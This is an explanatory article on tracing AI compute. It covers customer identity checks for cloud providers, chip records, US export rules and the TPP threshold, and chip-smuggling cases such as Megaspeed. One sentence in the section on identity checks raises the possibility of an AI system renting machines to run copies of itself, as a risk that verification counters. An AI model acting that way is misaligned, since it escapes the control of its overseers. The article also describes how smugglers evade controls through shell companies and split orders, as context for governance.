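# Tracing AI compute: customer identity checks and chip tracking

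## What does it mean to trace AI compute?

Tracing AI compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, means finding out who holds it, who uses it and where it is physically located. At large scale, compute comes from specialised chips in data centres, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that AMD and Intel had narrowed the performance gap by 2025, but not by enough to challenge Nvidia's dominance.

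Tracing AI compute relies on two kinds of record. An identity record contains a seller's or computing provider's information about its customers, including their names, owners, payments and compute use. Providers gather this information through identity checks, also called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, much as banks do with new account holders. A hardware record lists each chip's identifier, model, holder, location and transfers. Much of the official interest in both kinds of record comes from export controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, administers in the United States.

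### From designer to tenant

Nvidia designs AI chips but has no factory to make them, so it sends each design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is usually TSMC in Taiwan. The designer places the order, so it is the customer to check at this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for foundries and packaging firms. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), if a designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized" under these rules, the foundry has to start by presuming that an advanced logic chip falls under export control.

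The packaging firm takes the bare chip, joins it to its memory and tests it. The firm knows which foundry sent the chip and which designer will sell it. A server maker then builds several chips into one machine, eight in a common Nvidia system, and sells the machine to the company that will run it or to a distributor. The distributor resells it, perhaps in another country, and knows little about the buyer beyond what the buyer tells it.

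This is a weak part of the chain. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025), Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, described the usual smuggling method. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. The server maker's record of the sale is still accurate, but it names a company that no longer exists.

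If the machine reaches its intended destination, it goes to an operator, the company that runs the data centre. The operator can read the chips' identifiers from its own equipment and knows which customers it bills. Some of those customers are resellers, which rent capacity in bulk and rent it out in smaller portions. The final customer is the tenant, who uses the compute without possessing the chips. When capacity is resold, the operator may know only the reseller, and the reseller may know only the tenant.

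Ownership within a data centre can be just as divided. A US rule of January 2025, since rescinded, allowed for data centres where different parties own the site, guard it, own the computing equipment and have access to the compute, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. So each company in the chain normally knows its own customer but little about anyone else. Nvidia has no routine way to learn who the tenant is, and the tenant doesn't particularly need to know which chips ran its workload.

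### Four questions

There are four separate things one might want to know about a chip: who holds it, where it is, who uses it, and what they use it for. The holder and the user are the same when a company buys chips, installs them in its own building and trains its own models on them. But Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI development takes place on rented chips, and that a few large cloud providers hold most of the data centres outside China that could train a large model.

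| Question | Hardware record | Identity record |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chip? | The holder's name | Who owns and controls that holder |
| Where is it? | The last recorded place | At best, an address the customer gave |
| Who uses it? | Nothing, unless the holder is also the user | The customer, its owners, the amount of compute used |
| For what? | Nothing | Nothing certain |

The first row needs both records. A hardware record can show which company received a chip, but if that company is a shell, its name is of little use until someone traces its ownership to the ultimate parent, the company at the top.

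It is harder to trace what the chips are used for. A list of holdings may show that one company has a great many chips without showing whether they serve one enormous training run or a hundred small projects, a difficulty that an essay in the magazine Asterisk raised in 2023. Computing providers can learn somewhat more. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and measure the compute each job used, based on billing data and basic technical data that they largely have already. Providers could not confirm what kind of data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Knowing the type of job also would not reveal its purpose, because a training run for a drug-discovery model might look much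 the same on a bill as one for a weapons programme.

The distinction between holder and user also explains why there are two kinds of export control. Shipment controls require the seller to get permission before sending a chip to certain countries or companies. Remote access controls require permission before certain customers can use chips over a network, even though the chips themselves don't move.

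For a long time, US policy dealt mainly with shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology, as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a commenter warned that Chinese users could move their work to computers in other countries, possibly including the United States, and the agency replied that it shared the concern. By the middle of the decade, companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but seemed able to rent time on them elsewhere, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS has restricted the practice under a rule in force since 19 November 2026. Remote access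 complicates tracing because nothing in the hardware record, including the chip's holder and location, changes when such a customer logs in.

### Why governments want the answers

The most immediate reason to trace AI compute is to enforce export controls. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abilities that these restrictions assume but do not provide: verifying the user and the use after the sale, detecting diversion (the movement of chips to a holder, place or use that nobody authorised), and stopping restricted parties from getting the same compute through the cloud or by pooling weaker chips.

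The amount of diversion is disputed. Transformer cites a *Financial Times* investigation which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China through Southeast Asian ports within three months. Earlier in 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Outsiders have trouble testing either claim without a reliable list of where the chips are.

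A second group of reasons concerns very large training runs. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months between 2010 and 2023. Yet Sastry and colleagues point out that the US government typically learned of an advanced model only when its developer announced it. To change this, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required US companies to notify the government of any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the idea of requiring such reports persists.

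Sastry and colleagues argue for watching training, even though any harm comes from use, because training a frontier model takes a concentration of chips that is hard to hide. A single copy of a finished model runs on a fairly small amount of hardware, and people can share or steal copies. They concede that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated, and a modification after training that takes little compute may change a model's behaviour a good deal. A regulator can therefore use a trace of compute to decide which developers to look at, but learns much less from it about how dangerous their models are.

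A more distant use of tracing is to check compliance with international agreements. Arms control treaties often depend on each side's ability to verify what the other is doing, and a treaty limiting AI development would presumably need something similar. Sastry and colleagues suggest estimating a country's AI capacity from satellite images and data on power supply, or more exactly from an international chip registry (a database of individual chips and their holders). Most large data centres contain ordinary servers rather than AI chips, and the two kinds of data centre may be hard to tell apart in satellite images.

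### Why compute can be traced at all

Tracing compute depends on how it differs from the other ingredients of AI. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can make another at almost no cost. But a chip can do only a finite amount of work per second, and capacity that one customer is using is unavailable to others. Whoever has the chip can also deny others access, if necessary by unplugging it. In a line Asterisk quotes, researchers at OpenAI wrote in 2020 that chips come from physical materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable".

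Advanced AI chips also come from only a few companies and plants. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced ones, and it depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds these machines. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote. Asterisk put the number of plants able to produce advanced AI chips at fewer than two dozen worldwide, and noted that manufacturers already mark the chips with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. Starting a hardware record at the factory would involve only a few companies, but the record would become harder to maintain with every resale.

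At the other end of the chain, large users of compute are, for now, much easier to detect than small ones. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of the early 2020s. Each eight-chip system draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A site like that needs permits, a large grid connection and a building that shows up on satellite images. Sastry and colleagues also note that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that developers may eventually learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

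### Measuring compute

Rules about "large amounts" of compute need a unit, and US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) quotes the definition, which comes to

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length},$$

summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each such operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, hence the factor of 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip is working on. It is there for fairness: without it, a chip could double its score merely by switching to numbers half as long.

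*Whack-a-Chip* also calculates the TPP of a chip from Nvidia's Ada generation. Nvidia lists the chip's speed as 330.3 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure counts multiplications and additions separately, so it already includes the factor of 2, and the TPP is 330.3 × 16 = 5,284.8. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion such operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

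TPP adds up across chips, and regulators call the sum for a group of chips "aggregate TPP". The remote-access rule of November 2026 has its threshold at 12,000,000. In H100s that is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{16{,}000} = 750 \text{ chips}.$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats the same figure from the news site TechCrunch, for both the H100 and its successor, the H200. The two chips have the same figure because TPP counts only arithmetic, and the H200's main advantage is more and faster memory.

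By the power figures above, a cluster of 750 H100s would draw a little under one megawatt, about a twenty-seventh of what the Amazon cluster needs, so it would not stand out physically as AI supercomputers do. It is also small by the standards of frontier training. Running at full 16-bit speed without a pause, it would take more than four years to perform the 10<sup>26</sup> operations that Executive Order 14110 treated as notable. An export threshold of this kind therefore covers customers far smaller than monitoring of frontier training would, and a regulator would have to find many of them through records rather than aerial observation.

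The number of chips needed to reach the threshold is also shrinking. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs has doubled every 1.43 years. Reaching 12,000,000 TPP takes 375 chips with twice the H100's performance, or fewer than 190 with four times its performance.

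## How are the customers of computing providers identified?

Companies that rent out computing power can model their customer checks on those of banks. US law requires a bank to identify its clients and their owners, watch their accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a part of the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule for cloud companies, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The check is much the same in both, but Egan and Heim's would apply to a few very large customers and the draft rule's to almost every foreign customer.

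### The steps of an identity check

Suppose a Dutch company that the provider has never dealt with wants to rent 1,000 H100s for a month. The provider first collects information about the customer. For a company, Egan and Heim suggest the name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered office, tax number, and a list of directors and senior managers. The Bureau of Industry and Security had a shorter list that would also work for individuals: name, address, email addresses, telephone numbers, the means and source of payment, and the IP addresses from which the customer uses the account. Payments and IP addresses are useful because they don't depend entirely on the customer's word. If the company gives an address in Rotterdam but pays from a bank in another country and always logs in from a third, the provider has a reason to ask why.

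Next the provider verifies this information, for example by looking the company up in the Dutch business register and checking its directors' identity documents. The draft rule let each provider choose its own methods, as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief about the true identity" of the customer. A provider that could not form such a belief might refuse to open the account, or monitor it closely while trying again. Providers also needed a procedure for honest customers who failed the check. Verification would make it harder for an AI system to rent machines, for instance to run copies of itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim raise in a footnote.

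The next step is to identify the customer's owners. Both documents define a beneficial owner as a person who owns or controls at least 25% of the customer, or who exercises substantial control over it. Export controls use a different test. WilmerHale explains that US rules already restricted exports of certain advanced chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another country in BIS's Country Group D:5, which consists of countries under a US arms embargo. The provider therefore has to trace companies as well as people. Suppose the Dutch company belongs to a holding company in Cyprus, which belongs to a listed company in Shanghai whose largest shareholder has 10%. Nobody reaches 25%, so a search for beneficial owners might produce only the name of a chief executive, but the restrictions on those chips would still apply because the ultimate parent is Chinese.

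The provider then screens these names against government lists. The main American ones are the Treasury's list of people and companies under sanctions and the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names organisations that cannot receive certain US goods without a licence. Screening is quick, but it finds only people and organisations that a government has already listed.

A customer that appears on no list may still be a risk, so the provider rates it. Egan and Heim suggest several warning signs:

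- nobody can tell where the customer's money comes from;
- its directors are affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern;
- large amounts of data flow to or from such a country;
- it asks for far more compute than today's leading models need.

Banks put clients with a high rating through "enhanced due diligence", which in practice means more questions and more documents.

After the account opens, the provider watches for changes, such as a new owner, a much larger contract, or usage that looks like training from a customer that said it would only run a finished model. The provider also keeps records, which under the draft rule would describe the evidence the customer gave, how the provider verified it and how it resolved any discrepancies. It would have to keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Finally, the provider reports certain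 customers to the government.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no obligation to verify who was renting their AI chips. They proposed identifying customers before deciding which ones to stop. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers, partly because US cloud companies would lose business and China would be encouraged to build its own supply. They also considered rented chips easier to control than exported ones, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time and knows how much compute the customer has used, whereas nobody can recall a chip after export. They did want to bar companies on the Entity List from renting more than a certain amount of compute without a licence.

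Egan and Heim's scheme would apply mainly to cloud companies, although they left open whether it should extend to hardware sellers and to technology companies that train models on their own chips. A customer would be checked once the total number of operations it performed reached a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting this threshold at the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of the time. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of projects would have reached the threshold.

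That number would have grown quickly. Egan and Heim assumed that the compute used for training doubles every six to twelve months. At that pace, a threshold set at the 2023 frontier would be 8 to 64 times below the frontier three years later. They therefore wanted regular reviews, which might lower the threshold if algorithms improve or raise it if defences against misuse improve.

A provider applying such a threshold knows a customer's total only after the customer has used the compute. Egan and Heim thought this would seldom matter, because orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team, and GPUs were scarce enough that customers had to reserve them in advance. For everyone else, the provider would keep a running total with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at 100% if it had not completed the check. They expected few customers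 to be near the threshold, since most use either very little compute or an enormous amount.

The provider would keep most of the customer information itself and report to the government only customers that matched the government's "high-risk" profiles. Investigators could ask for the records of whom the provider had accepted or refused. A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could impose penalties or make a provider suspend a customer.

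Egan and Heim emphasize penalties because of what happened in banking. Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and compliance was low. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. It also led more customers to evade reporting, some by splitting their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could similarly split a project between several cloud companies. To catch this, providers would have to compare customers, which might violate antitrust law. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, could help by letting two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

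### The cloud rule of January 2024

The draft rule grew out of concerns about hacking. Executive Order 13984, issued on 19 January 2021, dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can obtain records. In October 2023, Executive Order 14110 added AI to these concerns. The Bureau of Industry and Security covered both orders in a single proposal.

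It covered every US provider of "infrastructure as a service", which means processing, storage or networking that customers rent to run software of their own choice. There was no minimum size, so even a free trial account or a small web server counted. Each provider would write its own customer identification programme and certify every year that it had updated the programme, stating how often it had failed to verify a foreign customer. It would collect basic information from all customers to identify which ones were foreign, but would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners.

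Resellers received special attention because they may not record who their customers are. An American reseller would count as a provider and have the same duties. A US provider could work with a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran an equivalent programme, and would have to end the relationship within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller did not. The Department could demand a copy of the reseller's programme at ten days' notice. Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as US providers. Commenters had argued that including them would go beyond the president's order.

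Providers would separately have to report any foreign customer, including a reseller's customer, that trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's identifying details and the existence of the training run. BIS did not say how large a model had to be. It planned to set the technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed. An American developer could train a model of any size without appearing in these reports. To close that gap, Heim and colleagues proposed that providers also record and validate domestic customers that use compute at frontier levels.

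The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The rule never took effect. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the text from March 2025. Neither a final version nor a formal withdrawal appears to have followed. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis. The reports on AI training and the duties concerning foreign resellers came from Executive Order 14110, which has been revoked. The check on foreign customers came from a separate 2021 order, so the revocation did not remove its legal basis.

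BIS has since used export controls to reach cloud customers. In May 2025 it issued a policy statement about supplying advanced chips to cloud companies that train AI models for firms with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treats such supply as a red flag for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The rule of November 2026 goes further. It requires chip suppliers to ask whether the customers of foreign data centres come from those countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

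When BIS asked in 2021 what cloud companies checked in practice, commenters replied that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an ordinary account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Egan and Heim thought that a provider might already do something close to an identity check for a very large order, if only to make sure that the customer could pay. The changes of 2025 and 2026 give providers good reason to ask more, especially about a customer's headquarters and parent company, but they do not show how thoroughly any of the large cloud companies now verifies the answers.

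### Estimating the size and type of a workload

A scheme with a compute threshold also needs a way to measure how much compute each customer uses. The billing and technical data that Heim and colleagues point to can be used to estimate this.

The size of a workload follows from the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours. Take the Dutch company with its 1,000 H100s. Over 30 days its bill shows 720,000 chip-hours. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a realistic figure might be 40% of that. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

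$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (30 \times 86{,}400) \approx 1.04 \times 10^{24} \text{ operations.}$$

This is about a hundredth of Executive Order 14110's reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. To reach the threshold, the customer would need to rent those 1,000 chips for about eight years, or 100,000 such chips for a month.

The least certain number in the calculation is the 40% utilization. At 30% the total would be 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>, and at 50% it would be 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. That difference matters little when the threshold is a hundred times higher, but it would matter for a customer close to the threshold. The provider can remove most of the uncertainty by measuring how busy the chips are, or it can assume 100% and get an upper limit of 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A customer that calculates with 8-bit numbers can get roughly twice as many operations out of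 the same hour, and the provider could not tell this from the bill alone.

Developers also use rented compute for more than a model's final training run. Egan and Heim note that they run many experiments first, so the total may be two to four times the compute of that run. If all 10<sup>24</sup> operations went towards one model, the final run might account for only a quarter to a half of them.

The total number of operations also differs from TPP, which measures speed. Someone who rents 750 H100s for four hours reaches the November 2026 TPP threshold but performs only about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations at 40% efficiency. Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover this customer.

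Working out the type of workload requires more judgement. A customer training one model on thousands of chips needs fast connections between them, because each chip handles part of the calculation and they constantly exchange results. The customer also tends to keep all the chips busy for weeks. A company that serves a finished model to the public can usually divide the work between separate groups of chips, and its use rises and falls with the number of users. Egan and Heim note that the provider knows from the order which chips the customer wants and how to connect them. They suggest network traffic as another possible clue, but leave that to future research.

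Customers may also try to disguise their workloads, and Heim and colleagues listed resistance to such evasion as an unsolved problem. Reinforcement learning has since made the distinction between training and use less clear, because a model trained this way spends much of its time producing answers, as it does in ordinary use. An estimate of a workload's type is probably best used as a reason to ask the customer a question. The estimate of its size is much more reliable because it comes from the chip-hours the customer pays for.

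### Privacy, cost and lost customers

The industry strongly opposed the draft rule. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the rule's effects on businesses and on users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information.

Proponents have a good reply to concerns about the privacy of a customer's work. A provider can add up chip-hours without looking at anyone's code or data, and already does so for billing. Heim and colleagues also note that governments have long given private companies similar duties, such as requiring airlines to verify passengers and telephone companies to retain records. If regulators later wanted to know more, such as what data went into a model, Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" could let a customer prove it without revealing the data itself, though this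 would need further research.

The reply is weaker for the identity record itself. Egan and Heim would have providers collect the home address, date of birth and government identification number of every beneficial owner and key employee, all of which someone could steal. Their warning signs also include data flows to certain countries, which a provider can notice only by monitoring its customers' traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, left out national identification numbers as too burdensome and unnecessary, and would have limited access to the records to employees who needed them.

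BIS put the annualised cost of its proposal between $270,672 and $171.7 million. Much of the gap comes from uncertainty about how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate assumes about 25 affected firms. The high one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, for a total of 1,837, although BIS thought most of these resellers would not be affected. The high estimate averages only about $93,000 per firm. For comparison, Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022.

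Egan and Heim argue that their scheme would cost little because it would involve only a few customers of a few rich companies, and those customers would already have prepared the same documents for their banks. This is convincing for a customer about to spend $50 million, but it does little to support the draft rule, which applied to accounts of every size. BIS estimated that identifying and verifying one customer would take 20 minutes on average. A provider with 100,000 new foreign accounts a year would therefore need about 33,000 hours, the work of some 17 full-time employees, and nearly all of those accounts would have nothing to do with AI.

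The commercial worry is that foreign customers will leave American providers. Some commenters told BIS as early as 2021 that they might move to foreign providers if the government could restrict their accounts. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, shared the government's aim of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

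Egan and Heim accept that the United States could drive customers away if it acted alone. They wanted it to agree on common standards with its allies, as the G7 countries did for banks when they set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989. The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused. This threat has little effect on ordinary web hosting, because customers can find servers almost anywhere. It is more effective for large-scale AI, because a customer who leaves an American cloud company will probably end up renting Nvidia chips from a foreign one. The November 2026 rule uses this dependence on American chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule places obligations on whoever possesses the chips after export, including data centre operators outside the United States.

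## Where do identity checks fail on their own?

A provider can carry out every step of an identity check and still serve the wrong customer. A company with genuine papers may be acting for someone else, or a reseller may stand between the provider and the person using the chips. A customer can divide its work among several providers, none of which sees the total. The provider may also be helping a restricted customer. A company that owns its chips doesn't need a provider, so it never goes through a provider's identity check.

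### Front companies

A front company's papers are usually genuine. Someone registers the company in the ordinary way, appoints a director and opens a bank account. But the papers don't name whoever pays for the goods and decides where they go.

Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes an electric appliance company in eastern China that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, for $120 million. US rules barred the sale of these chips in China, so the company went to a broker in Malaysia, who had it set up a Malaysian shell company with no visible link to its Chinese parent. A seller that checked the Malaysian company register would have found a real company. To find the problem, it would have had to ask why a company with no history needed 2,400 advanced chips and where it got $120 million.

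Front companies can also be American. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* covers a November 2025 indictment alleging that four people bought Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never did any real-estate business. According to the indictment, about 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, reached China this way, and the defendants received more than $3.8 million in transfers from China. The cloud rule that the Commerce Department drafted in 2024 would have required verification only of foreign customers, so a Florida company would have passed. Checking the source of payment might not have helped either, because a seller doesn't see the earlier transfers that funded the payment.

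Screening customers against government lists does little to catch newly founded companies. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS added names to its Entity List every 35 days on average between 2018 and 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. The pause lasted until 23 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal*. A shell company founded in January 2026 therefore could not have appeared on the list before that date, whatever it bought.

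### Resellers

When several companies resell the same chips or capacity, each can check its own customer properly without anyone checking the final user. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes such a chain. Nvidia sold about 2,300 Blackwell chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Aivres sold them in 32 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Indosat had bought them to serve INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Nvidia said its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, but the partner in this chain was Aivres, two steps away from the start-up.

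Lawyers told the *Journal* that the arrangement complied with the export rules of the time, and INF Tech said that it follows those rules and does no military research. The case therefore illustrates how a chain works, not a violation of the law. It also shows how much depends on the ownership test. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. That stake exceeds the 25% threshold for a beneficial-owner search but doesn't by itself make Inspur the ultimate parent.

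Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used the length of such chains to explain smuggling in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. He said diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*. This fairly describes what Nvidia can see from its own sales records, but it is less persuasive as an excuse, since a supplier of scarce chips can make its customers disclose whom they sell to.

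An identity record may not show which chips a customer used, even when no one disputes who the customer is. Alibaba confirmed that it had rented Nvidia capacity to Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. Asia Tech Review's *Alibaba, Moonshot and the US government squabble over what trained Kimi K3* reports that people close to Moonshot said the chips were H200s, that Alibaba denied this, and that the US official Michael Kratsios said they were Blackwells, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies. A record of the chips in the data centres Moonshot used could settle the dispute, but more information about Moonshot's owners would not.

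### Splitting work between providers

Suppose a customer wants 1,200 H100s. Together they have a TPP of 19.2 million, well above the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million. If the customer rents 400 chips from each of three unconnected providers, each provider sees only 6.4 million.

Dividing a single training run among three companies' data centres would slow it down badly, but a developer can train the final model in one place and do its experiments elsewhere. Egan and Heim estimate that half to three-quarters of the compute behind a model may go on work other than the final run, and other providers could do that work without slowing the run down. Reinforcement learning makes splitting easier still, because a model can generate practice answers on machines that exchange little data.

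If providers compared their customer lists, perhaps with the cryptographic method that Egan and Heim suggest, they would find a customer that used the same name everywhere but miss one that used a different subsidiary with each provider, unless the providers had first traced each subsidiary to its ultimate parent. There is little public evidence that AI developers split their work to avoid a threshold, though until recently they had little reason to.

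Hardware purchases can also be spread over several companies. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes a Singapore case in which two firms, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors allege that the buyers had reason to believe the servers were connected with criminal activity by Aperia. One man was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial, so comparing the two firms' officers would have revealed the link. Aperia, as the seller, was best placed to make that comparison, but it is also a defendant. No court has decided these charges.

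### Megaspeed

All of these checks rely on the provider to do them honestly. A provider that wants to serve a restricted customer or smuggle the chips can keep an identity record that looks complete but is false. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies it.

In *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Shilov traces Megaspeed to 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company with state-backed investors. Megaspeed was founded in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. In March 2023 it was renamed Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Alice Huang, who also goes by Huang Le and is not related to Jensen Huang, became managing director that month. In November 2023 a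 newly formed company, Swiftdata, became the sole owner.

Megaspeed then became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg found that it had imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025. Malaysian trade records show imports of at least 17,544 GB300 processors, then Nvidia's most advanced, in that month alone. They were worth about US$787 million, according to *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, a Bloomberg article in Hindustan Times.

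An ownership check before March 2023 would have revealed a Chinese parent. Later that year, it would have revealed Swiftdata, a holding company with no history, and two changes of owner within eight months. The company register lists the same man as sole director of Megaspeed and Swiftdata. When reporters from The Straits Times visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found an interior design firm. A careful seller would have asked who was providing the money and whether 7Road still had any control. But the changes of owner could have been genuine, and the public record doesn't settle who controlled Megaspeed when it bought the chips. Proof of a Chinese ultimate parent would have triggered export restrictions, but it could not have shown where the chips went.

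US officials noticed that Megaspeed was importing more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Jensen Huang gave the Senate a possible innocent explanation: data centres often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before installing them. But Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect the shipments, and Huang testified that Nvidia came to suspect over time that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes", The Korea Times reports. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, a decision US officials date to June 2025.

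Five months later, Nvidia nonetheless told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. It had visited 12 facilities belonging to eight companies in three countries and had sent its inventory checks to BIS. Bloomberg checked trade records and found that Nvidia's figures left out 50,000 chips that Nvidia's hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. When Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said it had now checked additional warehouses containing the missing hardware but would not say how many chips it had found there. Two of the eight data centre operators also told Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware, and Nvidia declined to comment on that discrepancy.

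If the 50,000 chips were all H100s, they would have a combined TPP of 800 million, about 67 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. In use, they would draw about 64 megawatts before cooling, enough to show up in a data centre's electricity supply, but metering couldn't detect them while they sat in unopened boxes in a warehouse. An inspector would have to open the boxes and compare the serial numbers with the sales records.

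The "no sell" decision also seems to have had limited effect. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* repeats a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months, either from other companies or from Nvidia directly. Nvidia replied that the Commerce Department had permitted the shipments. A ban that names one company has little effect if subsidiaries and resellers can still supply it.

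Three governments have looked into the case. The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. It requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, and in June its agents inspected Megaspeed's premises with Singapore officials, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments described the investigation publicly in November 2026 and announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang.

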